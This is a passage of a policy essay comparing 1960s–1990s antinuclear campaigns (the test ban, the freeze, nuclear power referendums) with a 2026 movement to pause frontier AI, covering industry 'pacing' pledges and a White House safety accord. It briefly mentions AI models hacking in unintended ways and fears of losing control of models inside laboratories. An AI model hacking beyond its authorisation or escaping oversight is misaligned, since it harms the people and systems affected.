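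Cousins spent more than three hours with Khrushchev that December, and five days later Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long letter about a ban. The talks then stalled over inspections. Khrushchev believed the United States would accept two to four a year. He had talked his colleagues into two or three, and he felt betrayed when Kennedy asked for more. In April 1963 Cousins went back at Kennedy's urging. After six hours Khrushchev accepted that the quarrel was "an honest misunderstanding", but said the next move was Kennedy's.

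Cousins proposed a speech, and the president's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, drew on Cousins's draft. At American University in Washington on 10 June, Kennedy announced that he had stopped American tests in the atmosphere and that high-level talks would open in Moscow. His aide Arthur Schlesinger thought the State Department would never have proposed such a speech on its own. The negotiators agreed on a treaty by 25 July.

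But Kennedy wanted a test ban before Cousins carried any message. James Goodby, who worked on the talks at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, recalls in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63* that Kennedy had decided by April 1961 to keep seeking the complete ban that Eisenhower had wanted. Congress created the agency that September at the administration's request. It took in most of the State Department's advocates of a ban, advised the president directly, and drafted the limited treaty that the United States and Britain put forward in August 1962, four months before Cousins first met Khrushchev.

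Larger departments had other priorities. Secretary of State Dean Rusk, for example, preferred an agreement to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries. Goodby thinks Kennedy would probably have put off the key decisions until a second term, which he did not live to serve, without the agency or without steady pressure from British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan.

Wittner, a historian of the peace movement, and Goodby, a former official of the agency, each emphasise the people they know best, but their accounts are broadly compatible. The agency supplied a treaty text, and Cousins helped bring Khrushchev back to discussing one. Neither had to persuade Kennedy, who already wanted a treaty.

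Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, favoured a ban too, and he lost several arguments. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jerome Wiesner* (1986), he describes women marching round the White House every morning and Kennedy telling him, "Your ladies are out there again." The marchers kept fallout on the president's mind, but they did not help Wiesner limit the number of long-range missiles to 400, as he wanted. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara settled on a thousand because the 1960 campaign had been full of talk about a Soviet missile lead and he thought Congress would punish a smaller request.

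When the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, Wiesner argued that the United States did not need to follow, since no essential weapon depended on the planned tests. Kennedy resumed anyway, under pressure from the military, the weapons laboratories, Congress and the newspapers. Wiesner admitted he could not disagree with the president about how much refusing would have hurt him.

Wiesner also remembered a tour that Kennedy made after the treaty. The president meant to talk about the environment, found little interest, and switched to the test ban. Audiences were so enthusiastic that he came home feeling he would probably have fought harder for a complete ban had he known how they felt. Wiesner was speaking 23 years later and may have embellished the story. If his account is right, the public support existed, but Kennedy underestimated it during the only months when it could have strengthened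 Wiesner's position.

The president mobilised the movement to help win the two-thirds Senate vote the treaty needed. He formed a Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban, and Cousins directed its campaign and debated Edward Teller on television. The military was a bigger obstacle. Goodby reports that in July the heads of the armed services declared the treaty was not in the national interest. By 12 August the Joint Chiefs had listed their concerns but supported ratification, according to the US State Department's *August 1963*.

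The Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty by 16 votes to 1, though Time noted that several of the 16 reserved the right to change their minds. As the full Senate began its debate on 9 September, NZPA-Reuter's *Senate Begins Debate* reported that Kennedy had agreed to reassure Congress that the treaty would not halt American atomic development. The treaty passed by 80 to 19. The Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, and most of his party's senators voted in favour, according to the Council for Livable World's *Nuclear Test Ban Anniversary* (2009). The citizens' committee probably helped, but Kennedy's promise was more useful than a television debate to senators with military doubts.

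Kennedy was assassinated two months later, and Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964. Most countries did not agree to ban all tests until 1996. A movement that relies on a few people at the top can lose them before they finish the work.

### Senators, secretaries of state and the freeze

Activists had been campaigning for a nuclear freeze for almost two years when Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, announced a freeze resolution in March 1982. Hatfield's support made it harder to call the freeze partisan. The resolution also provoked the White House, whose working group against the freeze included members from the CIA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The group's chairman told them to speak against the freeze across the country, according to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*.

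Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner offered a rival plan to go ahead with the new American missiles in Europe before any freeze, and Time's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control* reported that 61 senators supported it. The freeze campaign had found allies in the Senate, but a majority preferred this version, which would not stop anything for the time being.

Some experts joined the campaign to advance a goal they already had. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Arms Control*, supporters of the 1970s arms talks split over the freeze. Some doubted that it was a good proposal but endorsed it to push Reagan back to negotiations.

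Inside the administration, Secretary of State Alexander Haig used European protest in much the same way. He wanted the missiles deployed, but in early 1981 he argued for prompt talks with Moscow because NATO governments facing hostile publics needed them. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger complained of European "moaning and groaning", as quoted by Wittner in *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*. Haig prevailed, and in May Reagan committed himself to talks. But protest did not give Haig enough influence to set the American position, and the Pentagon got its zero option adopted over his objection that it was "not negotiable".

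George Shultz, who succeeded Haig in 1982, advocated negotiation more persistently but did not support the movement's larger aims. Reagan was more radical about abolishing nuclear weapons than Shultz, his supposedly moderate adviser. In the autumn of 1983, Reagan told him that if arms control remained an issue, he might go to see the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. According to Wittner, the idea horrified Shultz.

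The timing also suggests that Shultz did not need the movement for long. Ten days after his landslide in November 1984, Reagan wrote to Moscow to propose new contacts. *The Strategic Concept* recounts that Shultz prepared to relaunch the talks and brought in the veteran negotiator Paul Nitze. The freeze had just failed at the polls, so fear of its voters can hardly explain the move. Protest had helped to put negotiation on the agenda in 1981 and 1982, but by 1984 Reagan and Shultz were pursuing it for their own reasons.

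### How American physicists reached Gorbachev

The Soviet case began after Reagan announced his missile defence programme in 1983, when the physicist Evgeny Velikhov set up a committee of Soviet scientists against the nuclear threat. The committee wrote to American scientists to ask whether they still opposed such defences, and the Federation of American Scientists, an arms control group, replied that it did. Soviet and American scientists then visited each other's countries. Frank von Hippel, one of the Americans, recalls in *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control PART3* (von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2021) that his group hoped the Russians were influential but did not know whether they were, and had never heard of Mikhail Gorbachev.

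In December 1984 the Communist Party's Central Committee invited Velikhov to accompany Gorbachev on a trip to Britain. Three months later Gorbachev led the country and Velikhov was one of his close advisers. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) gives a first-hand account of what followed. Velikhov's circle advised against copying the American missile defence and recommended cheaper countermeasures. When Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council proposed the seismic stations in May 1986, Velikhov needed only a weekend to get government approval.

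The same network reached Washington through Christopher Paine, a congressional aide who attended a workshop in Moscow and then worked with Representative Edward Markey on the test limits that the House passed in August 1986.

Physicians had a similar channel. The American cardiologist Bernard Lown and his Soviet colleague Yevgeny Chazov, who treated Kremlin leaders, founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War in 1980. Gorbachev later said that his "new thinking" had absorbed the conclusions of physicians, scientists and antiwar organisations.

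*Unarmed Forces* concludes from Russian archives and interviews that such networks at times played a crucial role in Soviet policy. Physics Today's review of the book sets out the usual objection, that the Soviet Union was going bankrupt and Gorbachev had to stop competing. Written proof is scarce. Notes of a conversation in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994* record that Evangelista, the book's author, found less in the Soviet archives than one might hope. Much of the remaining evidence comes from participants, who may overstate their own part.

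Economic pressure explains why Gorbachev wanted to spend less, and he welcomed Velikhov's advice on missile defence partly because it was cheap to follow. Economic pressure does not explain why he let American seismologists work near a secret test site, an idea that came through the scientists' network. But Gorbachev had promoted Velikhov, and the leadership approved the idea in a weekend, which suggests they were already willing. The scientists had more influence on how he disarmed than on whether he wanted to.

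Insiders sometimes succeeded without a movement. At a workshop in October 1991, the American physicist Thomas Neff suggested to Viktor Mikhailov, the Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy, that his country dilute the uranium from surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. The resulting agreement used up 500 tons of weapons uranium from about 20,000 warheads, supplied about half the fuel for American nuclear power stations for two decades, and earned Moscow about $17 billion. A proposal that benefits both governments financially can succeed on its merits, but a pause would cost AI developers money, so officials who support one need political cover that Neff did not.

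### Who would help a pause in Washington

In the spring of 2026, Understanding AI judged that AI safety advocates were few and needed allies to build a mass movement, and it expected the industry to keep growing regardless. The advocates have since gained several allies in office. The table lists what some leading figures have backed.

| Who | Position | What they have backed | Effect on training new models |
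|---|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | Senator and representative | No new data centres until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation | Limits future computing; existing sites carry on |
| Josh Hawley | Republican senator | A bill with Democrat Mark Warner to track jobs lost to AI | None |
| Scott Wiener | Representative-elect, California | State safety rules for AI developers | Conditions, no halt |
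| Manny Rutinel | Representative-elect, Colorado | A state law on AI discrimination | None |
| Humans First | Conservative-led campaign group | Export controls and visa restrictions | None directly in American companies |
| Donald Trump | President | Opposes slowing down | Can veto a halt |

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced their data-centre bill in March, which gave local campaigners national sponsors. Sanders has since added bills that would pause advanced AI training. But both lead sponsors of the data-centre bill come from the left of Congress, whereas a Republican and a Democrat sponsored the freeze resolution together from the start.

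Hawley is the most obvious candidate for Hatfield's role. Asked in February about the risks of AI, he put Americans' loss of paid work "at the top of the list". With that priority, he might vote to slow the use of AI at work but see no reason to stop a training run.

Wiener and Rutinel know how to pass AI laws over industry opposition. California's governor vetoed Wiener's first safety bill in 2024, and Wiener got a milder one passed the following year. That experience should help him in the House, though it may also lead him to ask for less than campaigners want. Allies of safety rules still compete with allies of the Sanders camp. Wiener's opponents for the House seat, for example, included Saikat Chakrabarti, a former chief of staff to Ocasio-Cortez.

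Humans First shows how far concern has spread on the right. The group wants stronger guardrails, but the "America First AI Policy" described in *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026) seeks to keep technology from rivals, whereas a mutual pause would need a rival's consent. The group may still be useful to campaigners because half of Republicans already think AI is moving too fast, and a conservative group can tell Republican senators so more credibly than PauseAI can. Similarly, Dirksen's support in 1963 made it safer for other Republicans to vote for the test ban.

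The industry also has allies in both parties. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat, shares some of the public's worries but wants federal law to preserve "American innovation and competitiveness". As NDTV Profit points out, a determined opponent can stop or dilute a bill much more easily than supporters can pass one.

The spring judgement therefore needs only a partial correction. AI regulation now has many elite allies, including Republicans, but open supporters of a pause remain few and mostly progressive. The largest gap is in the presidency. Kennedy wanted a test ban and Reagan was privately drawn to abolishing nuclear weapons, so insiders such as Wiesner and Shultz were arguing for something the president already partly wanted. An official who favoured a slowdown today would have to argue against Trump's stated view, and would be unlikely to persuade him with polls alone.

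### Insiders at private companies

The scientists who built the atomic bomb worked for the government that would decide how to use it. In June 1945 James Franck and colleagues on the project in Chicago urged officials not to drop the bomb on Japan without first demonstrating it, but the government did so anyway. Dissenting scientists could resign or complain in secret, but the government was the only lawful buyer for their work, and secrecy kept them from explaining their reasons in public.

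Secrecy limited even well-placed insiders. Before the 1960 election, Wiesner knew of classified evidence that the Soviet Union had no lead in missiles, but he felt unable to tell Kennedy's campaign. The campaign made the supposed lead one of its main themes, and that theme later helped to defeat Wiesner's own case for fewer missiles.

AI companies' employees also sign confidentiality agreements, but they have a kind of leverage that the atomic scientists lacked. Few people can train frontier models and several companies compete to hire them, so managers have reason to keep them content. In July 2026 employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", but an open letter doesn't oblige a company to change anything. There is better evidence of influence at OpenAI, where staff objections preceded Greg Brockman's decision to drop his second donation to Leading the Future. However,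 a political donation is much easier to give up than a model.

Some campaigners now plan their protests around these employees. Michaël Trazzi, who organised the Stop the AI Race march, told Understanding AI, "We didn't try to have the largest anti-AI protest possible." He chose a demand that company leaders and staff could support, and said his main audience was people who had joined Anthropic expecting it to develop AI responsibly. He also considered support from Google employees crucial to his earlier hunger strike. Here too, a crowd gives sympathetic staff a reason to speak up.

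Many employees of AI companies own shares that could lose value in a halt, a conflict of interest that weapons scientists did not face. A researcher who quits in protest may also join a rival and continue the work there. Employees would be more useful to a pause if those at several companies asked for the same conditional halt, because no manager could then answer that competitors would carry on.

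Insiders who leave lose access but gain credibility. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research made today's systems possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic brought PauseAI its best week of recruitment. Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the field, shares Hinton's fears and has stayed in academia. Like Hinton and Coxon, he has no authority to order a company to stop.

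After the Chicago scientists failed, some of their successors gained influence by helping to start the Pugwash conferences, private meetings between scientists from both blocs. Reed (2024), in *Seismic Impact*, credits personal relationships of this kind with helping the 1963 treaty and later reaching Gorbachev's advisers. Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao have attended similar meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, since 2023.

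The antinuclear movement's experience with insider allies applies only partly to AI. AI campaigners already have friends in Congress who could pass modest rules, and company staff are possible allies with more bargaining power than the atomic scientists had. However, the campaigners do not have a president who wants limits as Kennedy did. Congress can force a reluctant president to act, as it did in 1992, when George H. W. Bush signed a law that halted American nuclear tests. But von Hippel and colleagues recall that enough senators came round only six years after the House had voted to limit tests, and AI campaigners can hardly wait that long. It would be sensible for them to build relationships with likely advisers to the 2028 candidates and with Chinese scientists before those people have influence, as von Hippel did with Velikhov. Campaigners should also show these contacts the size of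 their public support while a decision is still open.

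## When the target adopts the demand: concession and co-optation

Even with allies in office, movements seldom see a government adopt their whole demand. More often, a president or chief executive adopts part of it, sometimes in the movement's own words. Most campaigns that win anything win it this way, because protesters cannot sign treaties or pass laws themselves. Partial adoption also ends many campaigns. Once a leader seems to agree, people who joined out of alarm have less reason to march, and reporters no longer have a conflict to cover. The campaigners who carry on must explain why the offer falls short, which usually takes a more technical argument than the one that drew the crowds.

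### The treaty that moved testing underground

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 gave most of the people who protested against fallout what they wanted. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere and have not resumed. France and China did not sign and continued atmospheric tests until 1974 and 1980, respectively.

The superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. By later tallies, which include tests that both governments once kept secret, they conducted about 550 in the 18 years before the treaty and about 900 underground in the 18 years after it. Testing did slow from its peak after a burst in 1961 and 1962, but weapons designers could still try out new warheads, including the small ones that later let a single missile attack several targets.

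With the visible danger gone, the campaign shrank within a few years. SANE turned to the Vietnam War and led a large march on Washington against it in November 1965. Some activists still wanted to end all testing, but they could no longer point to a threat to children's health.

The campaigners may still have been right to accept the partial treaty. Kennedy and Khrushchev had already failed to agree on inspections for a full ban, and the American military would probably have fought one in the Senate. Holding out could have meant more years of fallout and no treaty. The campaigners lost more by having no strong second demand ready once the partial treaty was signed.

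### Reagan's peace language and the House votes

Reagan began to talk like his opponents while the freeze campaign was still growing. In a national radio address in April 1982, he said that a nuclear war could not be won and told protesters against nuclear war, "I'm with you." The Nation treats the speech as an attempt to co-opt the movement's energy.

A month later Reagan proposed that both superpowers cut the warheads on their long-range missiles by about a third. This let him claim that he wanted more than a freeze. But the plan would have made the deepest cuts to large land-based missiles, which carried most of the Soviet warheads, so Moscow was unlikely to accept it soon. In the meantime, American weapons programmes could continue.

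The offer gave nervous members of the House an alternative. When the House rejected the freeze resolution by two votes that August, it backed a substitute that supported Reagan's talks and called for a freeze after arms reductions. The freeze resolution that the House passed by 278 to 149 in May 1983 was weaker than the original. Under one amendment, the freeze would lapse if reductions did not follow within a set time, and the resolution was nonbinding in any case.

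Later that month the House voted to release money for the MX missile. At most 157 of its 435 members had not voted for the freeze, so any majority for the MX must have included dozens who had just endorsed a halt to new weapons. These members could tell freeze supporters at home about one vote and defence hawks about the other.

The movement's allies in Congress contributed to this outcome. Truthout's *Reviving the Nuclear Disarmament Movement* says that some politicians were too eager and took the freeze to Congress before the campaign had fully mobilised the public. Gallup's figures support this criticism, because public concern about nuclear war was much higher in December 1983, seven months after the House vote. A resolution voted on that winter would have been harder to water down, though nobody in the spring could have foreseen the rise in concern.

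### The charge of a Soviet plot

Reagan courted people who feared nuclear war while attacking those who organised them. In October 1982 he told veterans' groups that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating the honest supporters of a freeze. In November he told a press conference that foreign agents had helped to start the campaign. Asked for evidence, he cited two Reader's Digest articles and a report by the House Intelligence Committee. The committee's chairman replied that, according to the FBI and the CIA, there was no evidence that the Soviets directed or manipulated the movement. The Nation adds that Soviet agents had tried to influence the movement and failed.

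Groups outside government repeated the charge. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, circulated a paper called "Moscow and the Peace Offensive". From spring 1983, the evangelist Jerry Falwell ran full-page advertisements against the "freeze-niks" in more than 70 newspapers.

Reagan could say he agreed with ordinary people while accusing their leaders. The accusation did the campaign little harm at the polls, since voters in nine states approved a freeze within weeks of his October speech. It may have worked better on Republican politicians, who risked looking naive about Moscow if they joined the movement.

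### Did the words empty the demand or bind the president?

Those who think Reagan adopted the movement's language without its substance can point to the situation at the end of 1984. The superpowers had not agreed to a freeze, the MX missile had funding, and the campaign was fading. Voters who wanted peace could choose a president who said he wanted it too.

Others argue that Reagan's new position later made agreement possible. The Nation says that it gave Gorbachev the political room at home to pursue arms control. Truthout goes further and claims that the freeze, with the movements abroad, "forced a reversal of administration priorities and policies". That is too strong, because Reagan's own convictions and Gorbachev's initiatives also mattered. But some of what Reagan said and proposed did last. He and Gorbachev included his April 1982 sentence about nuclear war in their joint statement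 at Geneva in November 1985. The talks on long-range weapons that Reagan proposed in May 1982 eventually produced a treaty, which his successor signed in 1991. The zero option, offered partly to calm the public, also led to a treaty, which Washington could not easily refuse.

Both views are right, but about different years. Reagan's language first drained support from the movement. It later constrained his government, but only because a Soviet leader accepted offers that some American officials had expected him to reject. The movement had helped bring about those offers but could not make Soviet leaders accept them.

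### The companies call for a slower pace

AI developers adopted part of the pause campaign's argument in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies had to make models more capable at a slower rate. His reasons were AI's growing part in building its successors and the Hugging Face break-in. He argued that another year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He also wrote that society "must have a say" in how companies use the technology, which is close to the demand Irreplaceable had made two weeks earlier.

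Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He said that pacing did not mean halting training, and he thought the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to learn much from.

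The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* quotes Sam Altman agreeing the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promising the same kind of evaluators. A day later he welcomed a federal framework, but said companies need not wait for legislation to begin. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, then added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little to address fears of losing control of models inside the laboratories.

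These statements had a financial cost. AI-related shares fell around the world the following Monday, as Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported, and Anthropic was preparing to sell its own shares to the public. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) nevertheless points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but objects to letting the industry police itself. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* suggests that his call was an effort to pre-empt government regulation. It makes the same complaint about Demis Hassabis, now chair of Google DeepMind, who has been working on a proposed oversight partnership between government and industry.

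The suspicion is only partly fair to Amodei, who asked governments to make every other developer take his first step too. But a chief executive risks little by asking for a law that the president is unlikely to sign. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that on 14 September Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them, and called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". He also said that existing powers were enough.

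Amodei became more specific on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes federal legislation with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on the use of AI to build AI, and a slower pace overall. He presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as proof that the company believes in these principles. He also calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might develop the technology first, AI's benefits are large, and he thinks companies can build it safely.

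Supporters of a pause responded as an organised movement should, by accepting the offer and repeating the demand. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China would allow without a deal. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say whether he would favour a pause that included every relevant party. The question is useful to campaigners because a yes would leave only practical objections to argue about.

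### What a voluntary promise is worth

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had already committed the company to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026 the company dropped that commitment, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei called for a slower industry less than seven months later. He may well have changed his mind, since both his reasons arose that summer. Still, the company had kept the commitment in its policy only until competition made it a disadvantage, and nobody outside could hold it to the earlier version.

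The commitment to evaluators has gone better. In October Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, company computers, office space and access to internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other evaluators have less freedom, and those on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its permission to publish. Mowshowitz doubts that the companies are giving anyone the full access they promised, because they want to protect their intellectual property.

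METR has already published findings that Anthropic might have preferred to keep private. In a November study, METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The study began before the evaluators' commitment and was separate from it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of the conclusions matched his own, and conceded that heavy redactions made the work harder for others to check.

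Much of the year METR studied came before Amodei's call, so the finding does not prove that the call was empty. It does give campaigners a baseline. If METR repeats the measurement in 2027 and finds that the pace has doubled again, campaigners will have better evidence that the call was empty than arguments about his motives.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement in which the companies promised to monitor their models for dangerous skills and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor would also check the monitoring and report to an independent committee of the board.

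According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the government has appointed no common auditor and there is no single method of testing. Each company can choose who examines it and, to a large extent, how. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

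Like Reagan, Trump combined embrace with dismissal. He signed a safety agreement 15 days after calling the fear of an AI catastrophe a hoax. He also took over the campaigners' vocabulary, with an executive order the same day that directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows. Whatever Trump intended, this could make it harder to argue for a ban on superintelligence. If officials use that word for every chatbot, a ban will sound like a plan to abolish the chatbots people already use.

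Bipartisan Senate talks on the legislation had already stalled when the Accord was signed, so the Accord did not kill it. Everett and Gold (2026) reported the stall in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* hours before the signing. The talks had covered a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions. Two days after the signing, Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* that a Republican objection had blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner. The Accord still gives reluctant senators something to point to when voters ask what Washington has done.

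A federal law could be a weak concession too. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". No company promised anything like that in the Accord. But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the larger package it came from would also override, for three years, state laws on how developers build models. The Democratic representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates both supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits. These are therefore the easiest parts to pass. If Congress passed them alone and overrode stronger state rules in exchange, companies could describe the result as the regulation everyone had asked for. Amodei opposes that exchange and wants any federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed.

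### Four tests of a concession

A campaign has to decide quickly whether to welcome an offer, usually without knowing the target's motives. Four questions about the offer itself are easier to answer. Can anyone enforce it? Do outsiders check compliance without relying on the target for access or fees? Does it reduce the harm that people were protesting? Would the target face consequences for going back on it? The table applies these questions to the test-ban treaty and the White House Accord.

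| Test | Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | Yes, under international law | No |
| Checked by outsiders | Yes; each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests | In part; each company hires its own auditor |
| Aimed at the harm | Fallout, yes; the arms race, no | Unauthorised hacking, in part; the speed of development, no |
| Hard to reverse | Fairly; a country may leave on three months' notice, but none of the first three signatories has | No; a company can stop complying without legal penalty |

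The treaty did much better, though a disappointed campaigner in 1963 could fairly have called it a half-measure. It failed only on the arms race, which most of the protesters had not been marching about. Whether an offer reduces the harm therefore depends on which harm people fear. The Accord offers something relevant to people alarmed by the Hugging Face break-in, because its signatories promised to stop models from hacking in unintended ways, but it offers almost nothing to those who fear extinction or losing their jobs.

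The Accord could still improve. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the first deadlines, which the White House announced on 3 December. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" for a first meeting of each board committee by the January date. In the new year, campaigners can check which auditor each company has hired, if any, and whether the auditors may publish their findings.

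Reagan's radio address would have failed all four tests, but some of what he said in it later became treaty policy. The tests measure what a movement has won so far and cannot predict what a promise may lead to. A weak promise is worth keeping in public view because someone may later be able to hold the target to it.

Co-optation works almost the same way in AI. Developers have accepted the claim that AI is moving too fast but rejected a pause, much as Reagan accepted the fear of nuclear war but rejected a freeze. Reagan's promises later bound him, but this stage carries over only partly. AI developers have no counterpart to Gorbachev who can accept their offers and force them to deliver, and the president does not want binding rules. Congress could partly fill that role. If legislators wrote Amodei's speed limit into a short bill, he and Altman would have to support it publicly or explain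 why not. Pause campaigners could back such a bill without giving up their own demand, provided they decide beforehand what they will ask for when it passes.

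## Halting a profitable technology: nuclear power referendums and data-centre votes

Campaigners who distrust the promises of presidents and chief executives can sometimes put their demands to voters. Opponents of nuclear power tried this across North America and Western Europe from 1976, and opponents of data centres won nearly every local vote on them in November 2026. Nuclear power is a closer precedent for AI than nuclear weapons are, because anyone voting to stop a reactor had to think about what would replace the electricity and who would pay.

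### How voters decided on nuclear power

| Vote | Question | Result | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, June 1976 (Proposition 15) | Cut reactors' output unless owners accepted full liability for accidents and legislators certified their safety | Lost by about two to one | Milder conditions that the legislature had just passed stayed in force |
| Six other US states, November 1976 | Similar limits | All lost | No immediate change |
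| Austria, November 1978 | Start up the finished plant at Zwentendorf | 50.5% against | The plant never ran, and parliament banned nuclear power |
| Sweden, March 1980 | Choose among three versions of a phase-out | 39.1% for a gradual version, 38.7% for the fastest | Parliament set 2010 as the end date, then dropped it |
| Italy, November 1987 | Repeal three legal provisions that helped the state build plants | Large majorities for repeal | All plants closed by 1990 |
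| Sacramento, June 1989 | Keep the Rancho Seco reactor running | About 53% against | The utility shut it the next day |
| Switzerland, September 1990 | Ban new plants for ten years; separately, phase out all plants | Ban passed, phase-out lost | No new plants, but existing ones kept running |
| Taiwan, August 2025 | Restart the Maanshan plant | About 74% in favour, but too few votes to count | The plant stayed shut |

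Voters in Arizona, Colorado, Montana, Ohio, Oregon and Washington rejected limits on reactors in November 1976. But Montanans decided in 1978 that any new plant would need a public vote, and Oregonians decided in 1980 to block new plants until the country had somewhere to put the waste. Neither measure affected existing electricity supplies, so voters gave up nothing immediately by supporting them.

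Austria's result would have flipped if 15,000 voters had switched sides. The referendum was also partly a vote on Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, who backed the plant and had hinted that he might resign if he lost. That gave his opponents a reason to vote no whatever they thought of reactors. He stayed in office and won the next election comfortably.

The rules of a referendum can matter as much as public opinion. The Swedish ballot had no option to keep nuclear power indefinitely. In Taiwan, a proposed restart needed yes votes from a quarter of all eligible voters and fell short. In Lithuania in 2008, 91 per cent of voters chose to keep the Ignalina plant open past the closure date agreed with the European Union, but the referendum failed because turnout was 48 per cent and the law required half.

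### Why California's defeat still mattered

As Proposition 15 gathered support, California's legislators wanted to offer something less drastic. Shortly before the vote, they passed laws that allowed existing plants and those already under construction to go ahead. The state could not approve new plants until its energy commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of the most radioactive waste. Voters could then reject Proposition 15 and still feel that the state had done something.

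The condition soon stopped the Sundesert plant, which a San Diego utility had applied in 1976 to build in the desert near the Colorado River. The state turned it down in 1978, after the planners had spent $100 million. Nobody has seriously tried to build a nuclear plant in California since.

Two utilities sued, arguing that only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety. In 1983 the Supreme Court agreed with them about safety but upheld the California law. States had always decided whether they needed a power station and whether it was worth the price, and California had argued that a plant with nowhere to send its waste might have to close early, at great cost to customers. The utilities pointed to Proposition 15 as evidence that legislators had been worried about safety, but the justices declined to investigate the legislature's true motive.

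The federal government has still not opened a permanent waste site, so a condition that looked temporary has blocked new reactors for fifty years. AI campaigners can learn from how little the law's wording had to do with stopping nuclear power. A moderate legislator can easily support a condition the industry says it will soon meet, and that condition becomes a halt if the industry is wrong. The Superintelligence Statement works the same way, since its ban would last until scientists agree on safety. Opponents can fairly object that such a ban could last for decades without anyone intending it.

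The Supreme Court's reasoning also suggests a way around Congress. The package that Saxena described would override state laws on how developers build models, but it would probably leave intact the traditional state powers over land, water and electricity prices, which data-centre campaigners use.

### Votes, costs and interest rates

American utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978. By Hultman and Koomey's count of cancellations, the decline began before Three Mile Island. Utilities had planned for electricity demand to keep growing by about 7 per cent a year, which doubles it every decade. After the 1973 oil shock, demand grew at less than half that rate, and many planned plants were no longer needed.

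Interest rates caused the rest of the damage, because a utility borrows for years before a plant earns anything. For example, a hypothetical plant might cost $2 billion before interest, which its owner borrows in equal amounts at the end of each year.

| Construction time | Interest rate | Interest added | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 5% | $0.3 billion | $2.3 billion |
| 6 years | 12% | $0.7 billion | $2.7 billion |
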